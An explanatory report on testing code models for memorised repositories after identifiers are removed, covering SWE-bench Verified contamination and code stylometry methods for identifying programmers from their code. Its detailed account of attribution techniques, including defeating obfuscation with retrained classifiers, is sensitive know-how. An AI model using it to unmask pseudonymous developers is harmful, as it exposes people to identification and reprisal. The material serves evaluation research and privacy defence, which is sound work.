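# Can a code model recognise a project after its identifiers are removed? Code stylometry and tests for memorised repositories

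## Why evaluators strip the names from code

A code model is a large language model that can write and edit computer programs. It learns to do this by predicting the next fragment of text in a large body of source code, much of it from public repositories, the online folders where software projects keep their files. This training gives the model general knowledge, such as how a loop works or how programmers usually check a password. The model may also be able to reproduce a particular function, comment or bug fix from a particular project. Retaining specific training material in this way is called memorisation.

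Memorisation makes skill hard to measure, because tests of coding ability often come from the same public projects as the training code. Some evaluators try to avoid this problem by removing the names from the code. They may then ask the model which project the stripped code comes from. If it cannot answer, they take this as a sign that it did not memorise the project.

### How a public project gets into a model

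Most developers of code models never release their training data, so open datasets give the clearest view of how such data is assembled. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) ranks The Stack, a family of datasets from the BigCode collaboration, as the most influential of them. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* documents the newest version. Its builders listed the GitHub repositories in two public archives and had downloaded a snapshot of 224 million of them by 7 August 2025. To make a training set, Hugging Face dropped files with restrictive licences, kept one copy from each cluster of near-duplicates (preferring the repository with the most stars), masked personal names and passwords, and grouped the remaining files by project. That left 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

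The dataset stores each repository's name and file paths separately from the code, so whoever trains a model decides whether the model sees both. A snapshot from August 2025 already contains years of bug fixes, so a model can learn the repaired version of a function without reading the bug report.

Evaluators call a benchmark contaminated when its test material, or the repository that material came from, is in the model's training data. A model can train on a file without memorising it, but it may solve some tasks in a contaminated benchmark by recall, and its score alone does not show how many.

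### A benchmark that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable version of an older benchmark. It consists of 500 repair tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or request that a user filed) with the change that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the change, and must write its own change. Hidden tests then check that this change resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports in its current description, *SWE-bench Verified*, that 93 software developers helped select the tasks and that three reviewed each one.

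That care did not make the projects unfamiliar to models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django, and that half the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. They thought the models' training data probably included examples of the projects' architecture and style conventions, and even some of the individual issues.

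OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, bad tests and contamination. Reviewers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them, about a sixth of the whole benchmark. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

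The two faults make each other worse. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue never explicitly specifies, so a programmer working from the issue alone would have little reason to add it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and dated it to about Django 4.1 or 4.2 (4.1 is correct). Such a test favours models that remember the project and fails sound solutions written without that memory.

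OpenAI investigated the extent of contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from three companies about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced the original fix or the wording of the task in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a fix, including the line numbers, when prompted with only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened.

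*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models show signs of having seen a task before. Human experts gave each model a task's identification number, then revealed the issue piece by piece while withholding the code. They graded whatever the model produced that was not in the prompt. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 18% figure is safer evidence of leakage, since a model that knows Django well might name the right file for a bug it has never seen.

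OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but by July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) had estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls the retirement of SWE-bench Verified the most visible example of a problem researchers had flagged for years, and wants leaderboards to publish leakage checks with their scores.

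Such a check is a provenance test, meaning any test of where code came from or whether a model was trained on it. These tests often rely heavily on names. The method in *Trained Without My Consent* (2024), for example, uses the identifiers unique to a program to train a classifier that decides whether the program was in a model's training data. OpenAI's published probes also relied on names, since every prompt contained a task number beginning with the project's name.

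### One function, with and without its names

One of the fixes that OpenAI's probe drew out concerns Django's login code. This is the function after the repair:

```python
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    if username is None or password is None:
        return
    try:
        user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
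    except UserModel.DoesNotExist:
        # Run the default password hasher once to reduce the timing
        # difference between an existing and a nonexistent user (#20760).
        UserModel().set_password(password)
    else:
        if user.check_password(password) and self.user_can_authenticate(user):
            return user
```

The repair is the second `if` with its `return`. Without it, Django queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. GPT-5.2 produced that condition word for word when given the task number and part of the issue's title. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact fix, but this slightly overstates the match. The model put the check before the lines that look for the username among the extra arguments, so it would reject some valid logins.

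An identifier is a name that the programmer chose for a variable, function, class, module or file, such as `authenticate` or `UserModel`. Words like `try` and `None` belong to Python itself, as does the `get` in the third line. Identifier removal replaces the chosen names with placeholders, random strings or other words, and does so consistently across the program, so that it behaves as before. With the comment gone as well, the function looks like this (`self` stays, because almost every Python programmer uses it):

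```python
def f1(self, a1, a2=None, a3=None, **a4):
    if a2 is None:
        a2 = a4.get(C1.k1)
    if a2 is None or a3 is None:
        return
    try:
        v1 = C1.k2.f2(a2)
    except C1.E1:
        C1().f3(a3)
    else:
        if v1.f4(a3) and self.f5(v1):
            return v1
```

A good deal is still visible:

- The function takes an argument, `a1`, that it never uses.
- If `a2` is missing, the code looks for it among the extra arguments, under a key that the class `C1` holds.
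- If `a2` or `a3` is still missing, the function gives up with a bare `return`.
- The lookup goes through an attribute of `C1`, and the error that signals a failed lookup also belongs to `C1`.
- When the lookup fails, the code creates a new `C1` object, calls one method on it and throws the object away.
- The successful case sits in an `else` branch after the error handling, and ends in two checks on one line.
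- The indentation and line breaks are the original ones.

Removing the comment leaves the step in place but makes the discarded object look pointless. The comment explained that the extra work makes a login attempt with an unknown username take about as long as one with a real username, so that an attacker cannot tell them apart by timing.

The residual signal is whatever in this list still points to Django or to the people who wrote it. Code stylometry, which measures programmers' habits of layout, vocabulary and syntax, is the field with the most experience of finding such signals.

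### The same leftovers help one test and spoil another

In a recognition test, an evaluator shows a model some code and asks it to name the source project. A correct answer would prove little if the names were left in, since the model could read "django" off an import line without having memorised any of the file. Stripping the names removes that shortcut, but the remaining code must still contain some clue to its source. Without one, a model that had memorised all of Django would fail just like a model that had never seen it, so a failure would not show whether the model had memorised the project.

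Benchmark designers, by contrast, strip names to stop the model from using what it memorised. Chen and colleagues built a system that does this for SWE-bench Verified. It collects the names that a repository defines for itself, leaves Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries alone, and replaces the parts of each name with other plausible words. Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too. The system renames file paths in the same way. The model works on this renamed view while a translator converts its commands to run on the real repository, so the original tests still apply. Models solved fewer tasks after the renaming.

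In this setting, any clue that still identifies the project after renaming is a leak. If the discarded `C1` object is enough for the model to recall Django's login code, the model can still use what it memorised. Chen and colleagues guard against this by also reordering functions and rewriting the code around the fault.

When a model fails to recognise a project from code with the names removed, two evaluators may welcome the result for incompatible reasons. The designer of a renamed benchmark hopes the code no longer reveals which project it came from, while someone checking for memorisation hopes the model never retained the project. But if removing the names thoroughly is enough to explain the failure, the result doesn't show whether the model memorised the project.

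### What a clean negative result needs

Evaluators already rely on negative results from provenance tests, usually with a caveat. Epoch AI runs MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole open-source programs without seeing the source code. Models rebuilt several programs that had passed a "memorization screen" and failed on others that the screen had flagged. Epoch AI infers that memorisation did not dominate the results, but does not rule out that it contributed.

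Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, screened their own benchmark for memorisation by comparing models' successful patches with the originals. On tasks that reorganise existing code, the average overlap in added lines was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means identical. They found no clear evidence of memorisation but added that this does not prove its absence. The comparison detects only copied lines, so it would miss a model that remembered the design of a solution and wrote its own lines.

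A failed recognition test on stripped code clears a model only with the help of three claims:

1. Stripped code still holds enough information to single out its project.
2. A model that memorised the project can get from that information to the name.
3. A model that cannot name the project gains nothing from having memorised it.

Claim 1 is about the code rather than any model. The question is whether a reader with every public repository and unlimited time could tell that the stripped `authenticate` function came from Django, and not from one of the many projects that may have copied or imitated it. The answer may differ for a function of a dozen lines, a whole file and a whole repository.

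For Claim 2 to hold, training must have linked the code to the project's name, and the link must still work when most of the familiar words are gone. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), which studies how well models restore removed names, warns that a model may supply the correct original name because it has seen the code before, not because it has worked out what the code does. Its benchmark therefore uses recently created repositories. This precaution doesn't show how often models recognise stripped code or whether they could go on to name the project.

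Together, claims 1 and 2 support the inference from "the model did not name the project" to "the model did not memorise it". If either has exceptions, some memorised projects will go unnamed, and an evaluator who wants to trust the benchmark score has to rely on claim 3, that a model does not repair code from memory when it cannot name the project. If claim 3 is false, a model might not recognise that the stripped function comes from Django and still, given the version from before the repair, put the missing check in exactly the right place because it has seen the finished function many times.

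Claim 3 also assumes that the benchmark itself uses stripped code. If an evaluator runs the recognition test on stripped files but the benchmark on the originals, the model has access to the names again during the benchmark. In OpenAI's probes, even a task number was sometimes enough to get a model to produce the fix.

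## How source code identifies its author

Research unrelated to language models, such as code stylometry, can bear on Claim 1, that stripped code can still identify its project. Code stylometry researchers have mostly studied people instead of projects. Their standard task is authorship attribution, in which an analyst has a program of unknown origin and earlier code by each candidate programmer, and must choose the candidate who wrote the program. Demand for this work came from criminal investigations, plagiarism cases and copyright disputes.

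### Layout, vocabulary and syntax

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) sorts a programmer's measurable habits into layout, lexical and syntactic features. Django's `authenticate` function, with its names and comment in place, has examples of all three.

Layout features describe the white space around the code. `authenticate` indents each level with four spaces, never a tab, and has no blank lines. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measure only six layout features, including the ratio of white space to other characters and, for C++, whether an opening brace gets its own line. Layout is easy to measure, but a formatting tool can automatically rewrite all of it.

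Lexical features count words and symbols. In `authenticate`, `if` occurs three times, `UserModel` four times and `for` not at all, and the function has five parameters. Nearly all lexical features count single words, with one feature for each distinct word in the collection, so they include the names that programmers chose. A collection of nine files from each of 250 programmers had about 55,000 such features.

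Researchers differ on whether comments are a lexical or a layout feature. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues treat the number of comments divided by the length of the file as lexical, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, list comments under layout. A count misses most of what a reader would notice about the comment in `authenticate`. That comment stands on its own lines above the statement it explains, is a full sentence with a capital letter and a full stop, gives a reason instead of restating the code, and ends with a ticket number in brackets. Early researchers tried to use such details. Frantzeskou, Stamatatos and colleagues (2007), in *Identifying Authorship by Byte-Level N-Grams*, mention the placement of comments, spelling errors and how well the comments match the code, but object that many of these features needed a person to judge them.

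Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together grammatically. Each node stands for one construct, such as a condition or a function call, and its branches lead to the parts of that construct. Names and values sit at the ends of the branches, in the leaves. The check that repaired `authenticate` has this tree, slightly simplified:

```
If
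├── Or
│   ├── Is
│   │   ├── username
│   │   └── None
│   └── Is
│       ├── password
│       └── None
└── Return
```

A programmer could get the same behaviour from two checks, one for `username` and one for `password`, each with its own `return`. The tree would then have two `If` nodes and no `Or`. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues count pairs of connected nodes, such as `If` with `Or` below it, and call them node bigrams. They also record how deep in the tree each kind of node tends to be. Reformatting the code or deleting its comments doesn't change these numbers.

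Li and colleagues list 23 stylistic choices for C, C++ and Java. For example, a programmer may write `i++` or `i+=1`, use `for` or `while`, declare variables at the top of a block or where they are first needed, and combine conditions or keep them separate. No single choice identifies an author, but twenty independent two-way choices would allow about a million combinations. Real habits yield far fewer because they are correlated and people are inconsistent, but a classifier can still distinguish authors fairly well by combining individually weak clues.

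### SCAP: counting shared scraps of text

Frantzeskou and colleagues ignored grammar altogether. Their method, Source Code Author Profiles or SCAP, works on n-grams, which here are all the runs of n consecutive characters in a file, including spaces, tabs and line breaks. (Strictly, SCAP counts bytes, which for ordinary source code comes to the same thing.) The procedure is short:

1. Join a candidate's known programs into one file.
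2. Cut the file into overlapping n-grams and rank them by frequency.
3. Keep the L most frequent. This list is the candidate's profile.
4. Make a profile of the disputed program in the same way.
5. Count the n-grams that the disputed profile shares with each candidate's, and choose the candidate with the highest count.

Frequencies matter only for the ranking. Once an n-gram is in a profile, it counts once, however often the author used it.

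Suppose that Anna's only known line of code is `if user is None:` and Ben's is `if not user:`. The disputed line is `if name is None:`. With n set to 3, and an underscore standing for each space, the count goes as follows:

| Candidate | N-grams in profile | Shared with the disputed line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14 | `if_` `_is` `is_` `s_N` `_No` `Non` `one` `ne:` | 8 |
| Ben | 10 | `if_` `f_n` | 2 |

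SCAP chooses Anna because she habitually compares things with `None`; neither candidate has ever used the variable `name`. Ben's `f_n` matches by coincidence, since the `n` comes from `not` in his code and from `name` in the disputed code. A real profile holds hundreds or thousands of n-grams, so a few such coincidences are harmless.

Frantzeskou and colleagues first tried SCAP on 133 C++ programs by six authors, taken from a collection on which the best earlier method had reached 88% accuracy. With most of the settings they tried, SCAP identified the author of every program. They then deleted the comments from 51 Java programs by eight authors, and accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%, depending on n and L. These tests are small, and a single mistake among 51 programs lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Frantzeskou and colleagues concede that the choice of settings is also a weakness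 in court, because a dishonest examiner could try several and report the one that names the person they want to blame. They advise running a range of settings.

A single n-gram can contain part of a name, a keyword, punctuation and a space. A correct attribution by SCAP therefore doesn't show which kind of habit identified the author. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues objected that n-grams alone cannot represent a preference for deeply nested code or unusually long functions, so their own method starts from the syntax tree.

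### The 2015 pipeline

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their programs from Google Code Jam, an international contest in which everyone works through the same sequence of problems. They ran each C++ file through a parser that tolerates incomplete code, then computed the layout, lexical and syntactic features. For 250 programmers this produced close to 120,000 features, most of them zero for any given file. Having so many features is risky because a rare word may occur in one person's files by chance, and a classifier that relies on it will fail on that person's next program.

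To thin them out, they used information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the author:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

A is the author, M is the feature, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With four equally likely candidates, H(A) is 2 bits. If two of them always indent with tabs and the other two always use spaces, checking the indentation narrows the field to two candidates. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the feature provides 1 bit of information. If all four use spaces, it provides none and the pipeline drops it. With 250 equally likely candidates, the uncertainty starts at almost 8 bits. A yes-or-no feature can provide at most 1 bit, so identifying the author requires many features.

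Only 928 features had any information gain. Of these, 44% were syntactic, 1% were layout and the rest were lexical.

The last step is a random forest, a collection of decision trees (unrelated to syntax trees). A decision tree applies a series of tests to a file, such as whether it has more than a certain number of `while` loops, and ends at an author's name. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained 300 trees. They used a random sample of the training files for each tree and a few randomly chosen features as the candidates for each test, so the trees tended to make different mistakes. The forest outputs the name with the most votes.

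Each programmer had nine files, averaging 70 lines. The classifier trained on eight and attributed the ninth. Among 250 people who had solved the same nine problems, it was right 91.78% of the time with all the features and about 95% with a selected subset. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. Selecting features on the test data can inflate accuracy, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the features selected on their 2014 data to 250 contestants from 2012, and accuracy was 96.83%. With 1,600 programmers, accuracy was still above 90% (94% in their abstract, 92.83% in their introduction).

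They also tested the feature families separately on 62 programmers. All the features together scored 97.67%, the syntactic features alone 96.06%, and everything except the syntactic features 88.89%.

The experiment does not establish that grammar alone identifies programmers, so the 96% accuracy does not estimate how well the method would work after identifiers are removed. The syntactic features include counts of the words in the leaves of the tree, and many of those words are identifiers. The node bigrams, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found to be the most discriminating features, must also contain words from the leaves, because the parser distinguishes only 58 kinds of node. Those allow at most 3,364 different pairs, but the 250 programmers' code produced about 45,000.

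A random forest always attributes a file to someone in its training set, even if the true author isn't there. To test whether such errors could be detected, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a forest on 30 programmers and gave it 420 files by 30 other people. Every attribution was wrong, but none received more than 14.7% of the votes, so a rule rejecting any attribution below 15% would have rejected them all. The same rule rejected only six of 150 new files by the original 30 programmers, though four of those six had been attributed correctly.

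### A few lines at a time

Contest files are complete programs by one person, but in an ordinary repository several people edit the same file, and one person may contribute only a few scattered lines or conditions. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) tested whether such small contributions are enough to identify who wrote them. They collected C++ repositories from GitHub and used `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line, to divide the code into fragments, each an unbroken run of lines by the same person. They kept 106 programmers with at least 150 fragments each, and classified the fragments with features and a random forest modelled on the 2015 pipeline.

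The fragments averaged 4.9 lines. Among the fragments from 15 programmers whom Dauber and colleagues described in detail, more than half were a single line. Even so, the random forest attributed about 70% to 73% of individual fragments to the right person out of 106 (Dauber and colleagues report both figures). Mistakes were more common on shorter fragments, and many misattributed fragments contained only very basic programming structures.

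Accuracy rose steeply when they pooled fragments from the same account. They did not paste the code together. The forest classified each fragment separately, they averaged the shares of the vote that each candidate received, and the candidate with the highest average won. With three candidates and two fragments, it might look like this:

| | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fragment | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
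| Second fragment | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

Anna comes second on both fragments and first overall. The method works because the true author tends to get a fair share of the votes on each fragment, while the wrong votes go to different people on different fragments. With 106 programmers, it reached 95% accuracy with two fragments and 99% with fifteen. Dauber and colleagues also built a deliberately crude forest, which was right on 38% of single fragments but reached 77% accuracy with two fragments and 99% with fifty.

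Pooling matters when an evaluator decides how much code to show in a recognition test, because a dozen stripped lines may be close to anonymous even if their repository is not. But pooling also requires knowing that the fragments belong together, and here that was known because they came from the same account.

There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. First, `git blame` attributes each line to the last person who changed it, who may only have adjusted it, and some of the code may be copied from elsewhere. Second, someone who works on one part of one program will use the same vocabulary in fragment after fragment, and a classifier can use that vocabulary to identify them without learning anything about style. Dauber and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated some of their pooled results.

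### From hand-made features to language models

SCAP and the 2015 pipeline count features that people chose in advance. In 2018 Mohammed Abuhamad and colleagues instead used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one piece at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The network learns which patterns separate one author from another. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method is over 90% accurate on thousands of programmers, whatever the programming language. But when Choi and colleagues ran it and the 2015 pipeline on the same 204 contestants, Abuhamad's method scored 84.98% and the 2015 pipeline 90.50%.

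*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) surveys 47 studies published between 2012 and 2025. Neural networks appeared in 32 and random forests in 23, often in the same study. Random forests, the older tool, may have survived because they need less data and computing power, and because an expert witness can more easily explain how they reached a result.

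The more accurate method now is to take a language model already trained on code and fine-tune it, which means training it further on code labelled with its author. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) compares seven models fine-tuned this way, with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, with an earlier neural network that learns from paths through the syntax tree. The study used about 12,000 programs by 463 developers, some of them from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises.

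| Source of the code | Programmers | Earlier network | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, C++ | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Code Jam, Java | 74 | 94% | 99% |
| Code Jam, Python | 66 | 71% | 98% |
| GitHub, C | 66 | 77% | 96% |
| GitHub, Java | 39 | 97% | 100% |
| LeetCode, six languages | 198 | 32% | 74% |

Perfect accuracy among 20 people is less impressive than 95% among 250, so the table gives little indication of how these models would compare with the 2015 pipeline on its own data. They do clearly improve on the earlier network, with the largest gain where the task is hardest.

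Accuracy on the LeetCode solutions also rose with their length. DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on that collection, correctly attributed half of the solutions of up to 50 tokens, 76% of those between 201 and 500 tokens, and 82% of those between 501 and 1,000. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens for reliable attribution with the larger models. The `authenticate` function would probably be shorter than that.

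Fine-tuning still requires labelled code by every candidate author. Choi and colleagues instead asked general-purpose models, without training them, whether two programs had the same author. They drew 200 pairs of C++ programs from Code Jam. In half of the pairs, the same person had written both programs. The programs in a pair always solved different tasks. They tried eight models, with prompts of varying detail.

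The two best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were right on about 89% of the pairs. They did best with a prompt that told them to consider layout, lexical and syntactic features. Both scored 0.78 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the weaker models were close to guessing. Llama 2 7B answered "same author" for nearly every pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same detailed prompt, answered "different authors" for almost every pair, so it was right about all 100 different-author pairs but recognised only 7 of the 100 same-author pairs.

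Code Jam solutions are public, and Choi and colleagues warn that the models may have trained on them. To test the models on newer code, they gathered C++ files that 500 GitHub users had committed between May and October 2024, and gave the models one reference file per user. Because 500 files would not fit into one prompt, they ran a tournament. The model compared the test file with up to 12 reference files at a time and picked the closest match, and the winners advanced until one was left. GPT-4o identified the right person for 66% of 300 files and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 65%, compared with the 0.2% expected from random guessing.

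Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are more likely to understate than overstate what a current model could do. It is less certain what the figures measure, because each repository had only one contributor. If the reference file and the disputed file came from the same repository, a model could match them by subject, shared names or standard headings, which would in effect be recognising the project. The programs also kept all their identifiers and comments.

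### Contest code and ordinary code

Many of the field's best-known accuracy figures come from programming contests. Of the 47 studies in the survey by Horváth and colleagues, 25 used code from Google Code Jam and 15 used code from GitHub. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain the advantage of contest code with the example of a shared project in which Bob writes the user interface and Alice writes the network code. A classifier could tell their files apart perfectly by recognising what the code does, but it would then fail if Alice wrote an interface. In a contest, everyone solves the same problems, so a classifier can't use the subject of the code to identify its author.

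Attribution also tends to be more accurate on contest code than on fragments from ordinary repositories, even though having programmers solve identical tasks seems to lower accuracy. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested 250 programmers on a mixture of problems from different years, accuracy rose from 95% to 98%. They suspect that the solutions to different problems gave the classifier additional clues. Similarly, in the LeetCode results, C++ solutions to an exercise called Power of Two were among the most frequently misattributed programs. The exercise has one clearly fastest method, which most people used, so their programs were nearly alike.

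Dipongkor and colleagues use the same convergence to explain a difference between languages. DeepSeek-Coder correctly matched about 72% of the C++ solutions to their authors, and 95% of the C# ones. That comparison is less reliable because their collection has 142 authors who wrote C++ and only four who wrote C#, so a model that can detect the language has far fewer candidates for the C# solutions.

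The contest files have other advantages:

- One person wrote the whole file, and the contest's records show who it was.
- The files in the 2015 study averaged 70 lines, against 4.9 for the GitHub fragments.
- No style guide, reviewer or colleague has smoothed out the author's habits.
- Researchers can pick the same number of files for each person.
- Contestants can carry their setup code from one problem to the next. Several of the 23 choices that Li and colleagues list, such as how a C++ program prepares its input and output, are of this kind.

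Length probably accounts for much of the gap. The best fine-tuned models reached 96% and 100% when given whole GitHub files instead of fragments, about as high as on contest code. But whole files raise the Alice and Bob problem again, because one person's files often belong to the same project.

Frantzeskou, MacDonell and colleagues (2011), in *The significance of user-defined identifiers in Java source code authorship identification*, avoided this problem for open-source code. They chose eight authors with two projects each, and used one project from each author for training and the other for testing. A classifier that had only learned to recognise a project would fail. Such designs matter more for this report's question than a small gain in accuracy, because they separate an author's traits from those of the project.

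Horváth and colleagues note that experiments almost never include code by several authors. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the results to Django, where many people have edited the same files. However, an evaluator who wants to name a project can use what the code is about, a clue that attribution researchers work hard to exclude.

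## What is left when names, comments and layout are removed

Almost all the accuracy figures given so far come from code with its original names. To measure what the names contribute, Frantzeskou and colleagues, in a 2011 study of Java programs, disguised one kind of name at a time and repeated the attribution with SCAP, the method that counts shared scraps of text.

### Names that help and names that mislead

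Frantzeskou and colleagues used two collections of programs, and deleted the comments from both but left the layout alone. The first is the open-source set, split by project, with 35 programs by eight authors, 18 for training and 17 for testing. The second has 54 programs that eight students wrote for an introductory Java course. Most of these did similar things, such as sorting or searching a list. The instructor had probably influenced the naming, and some students had plagiarised.

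They separated the names of simple variables, which hold basic values such as a number (`year`), from the names of methods, the functions that belong to a class (`getYear`). They put class names in another group with the names of variables that hold objects (`ex` for an exception). They replaced each name with a code such as `a15b15`, and gave the same name a different code in every program, so an author who always called a variable `total` could no longer be recognised by that habit. They did this to both the training and test programs.

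The table shows the average accuracy over 56 combinations of n-gram length and profile size. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Names disguised | Open-source programs | Student programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| Simple variables | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Methods | 73.3% | 80.9% |
| Classes and objects | 67.9% | 77.0% |
| All of these | 78.4% | 86.8% |

SCAP matches text, so a name helps only if its author reuses it and other people don't. Names like `i`, `mid`, `year` and `getInteger` appeared in several people's programs, and this shared text made some programs match the wrong author. Disguising these names removed the false matches. Class and object names were distinctive enough to help. In the open-source set, people must have reused some of these names, or parts of them, across projects.

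The separate effects don't add up to the combined one. On the open-source programs, disguising simple variables and disguising methods each gained about one point, while disguising classes lost more than four. These sum to a net loss of about two points, but disguising everything gained six. SCAP's counting rule probably explains the difference. Since repeats of an n-gram add nothing to the score, a common word such as `value` keeps causing false matches as long as it remains in any kind of name.

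These samples are small. Six points is about one program in 17, and all 56 settings reuse the same programs. The study's very low p-values therefore show that the effect is stable across settings, but not that it would recur with other programmers. Still, nothing in either collection suggests that renaming everything hides the author. Frantzeskou and colleagues recommend disguising names before attributing code, and warn plagiarists that renaming everything may make the original author easier to identify.

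Layout may have supplied much of the remaining signal. An earlier study by the same group, *Examining the significance of high-level programming features in source code author classification* (2008), removed one feature at a time from Java and Common Lisp programs. Comments, layout and package names affected accuracy, but the names programmers chose themselves did not appear to. The group did not test these differences for statistical significance.

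### Attribution without comments or layout

Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, deleted comments and standardised the layout before every measurement. They regard attribution as a threat because a repressive government could identify a pseudonymous developer of anti-censorship software by comparing it with any code the developer had published under their real name. They therefore call the analyst an attacker, and they tested whether changes to the code would prevent attribution.

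The contest collection contains 240 C programs by 30 Google Code Jam contestants, who all solved the same eight tasks. The classifiers trained on the solutions to seven tasks and predicted who wrote each solution to the eighth, with each task used once as the test.

The GitHub collection contains 1,284 C files from 391 repositories by 81 developers. Horlboge and colleagues kept one repository per developer for testing and trained on the others. They included only files with 50 to 5,000 lines, at least five commits, and one person responsible for at least 90% of the lines. They also excluded repositories with more than 100 authors, a limit that would have ruled out Django.

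They used two established classifiers, the 2015 random forest and Abuhamad's neural network, which sees only words and symbols. As a check, they ran both on an existing collection of C++ programs, where the forest was 90% accurate and the network 88%. Accuracy was much lower on the new collections, even before anyone had disguised a name:

| Collection | Random forest | Neural network | Guessing |
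|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 30 authors | 69% | 75% | 3% |
| GitHub, 81 authors | 28% | 35% | 1% |

Horlboge and colleagues suggest three causes for the drop in accuracy. The new collections had no comments or individual layout, C gives programmers fewer ways to differ than C++ does, and the GitHub files do many different things. These all changed together, so the drop of about 20 points on contest code doesn't measure how much comments and layout contributed. But about a third of the GitHub attributions were still correct, across projects and among 81 candidates.

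### Scrambled names and a retrained attacker

Horlboge and colleagues then disguised the code in four ways. The mildest form of obfuscation, meaning deliberate changes that make code hard for people to understand, came from a commercial tool called Stunnix. It scrambles names, numbers and text strings and leaves the structure alone. Take a small C function that reads some prices and adds them up:

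```c
int read_total(int count) {
    int total = 0;
    while (count--) {
        int price;
        scanf("%d", &price);
        total += price;
    }
    return total;
}
```

After treatment of this kind, it would look roughly like this:

```c
int z91c0d4e2a7(int z3fb86a5510) {
    int zc47e19d08b = (0x1a2f - 0x1a2f);
    while (z3fb86a5510--) {
        int z08d5f7e36c;
        scanf("\x25\x64", &z08d5f7e36c);
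        zc47e19d08b += z08d5f7e36c;
    }
    return zc47e19d08b;
}
```

The code still counts down inside the loop condition, declares a variable inside the loop and uses `+=`, all habits of the programmer. It also keeps the call to `scanf`, a standard function for reading input.

Tigress, a much heavier obfuscator, destroys most of this. It merges the program's functions into one, translates that function into instructions for an invented machine, and adds an interpreter to run them. It also inserts random functions, builds text strings only when the program runs, and hides calls to library functions.

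The other two disguises keep the code readable. Normalisation applies 13 fixed rules, such as renaming variables to `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, and rewriting `total += price` as `total = total + price`. Imitation searches for changes that make a classifier attribute the code to another author, so it needs access to the classifier.

An unaware attacker trains on ordinary code and doesn't know that anyone has altered the test programs. A retrained attacker knows which tool the author used, applies it to the suspects' known programs and trains on the results. The published paper shows most of these accuracies only in charts. An earlier version, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), gives exact figures for the contest code:

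| Disguise | Forest, unaware | Forest, retrained | Network, unaware | Network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunnix | 37% | 63% | 39% | 50% |
| Tigress | 3% | 25% | 3% | 12% |
| Normalisation | 20% | 53% (mixed) | 15% | 53% (mixed) |
| Imitation | 12% | 69% (mixed) | 5% | 56% (mixed) |

Stunnix cut the forest's accuracy from 69% to 37%, but retraining on scrambled code raised it to 63%, so most of the loss came from the forest's original training and only about six points from missing information. A forest trained on ordinary code contains many tests such as whether the word `count` occurs more than twice. Such words don't occur in a scrambled file, so the file follows the "no" branches to whichever author is at the end. After retraining, the forest makes little use of names and relies on loops, operators and the shape of the syntax tree instead. The network, which has no syntactic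 features, recovered only 11 of the 36 points it had lost.

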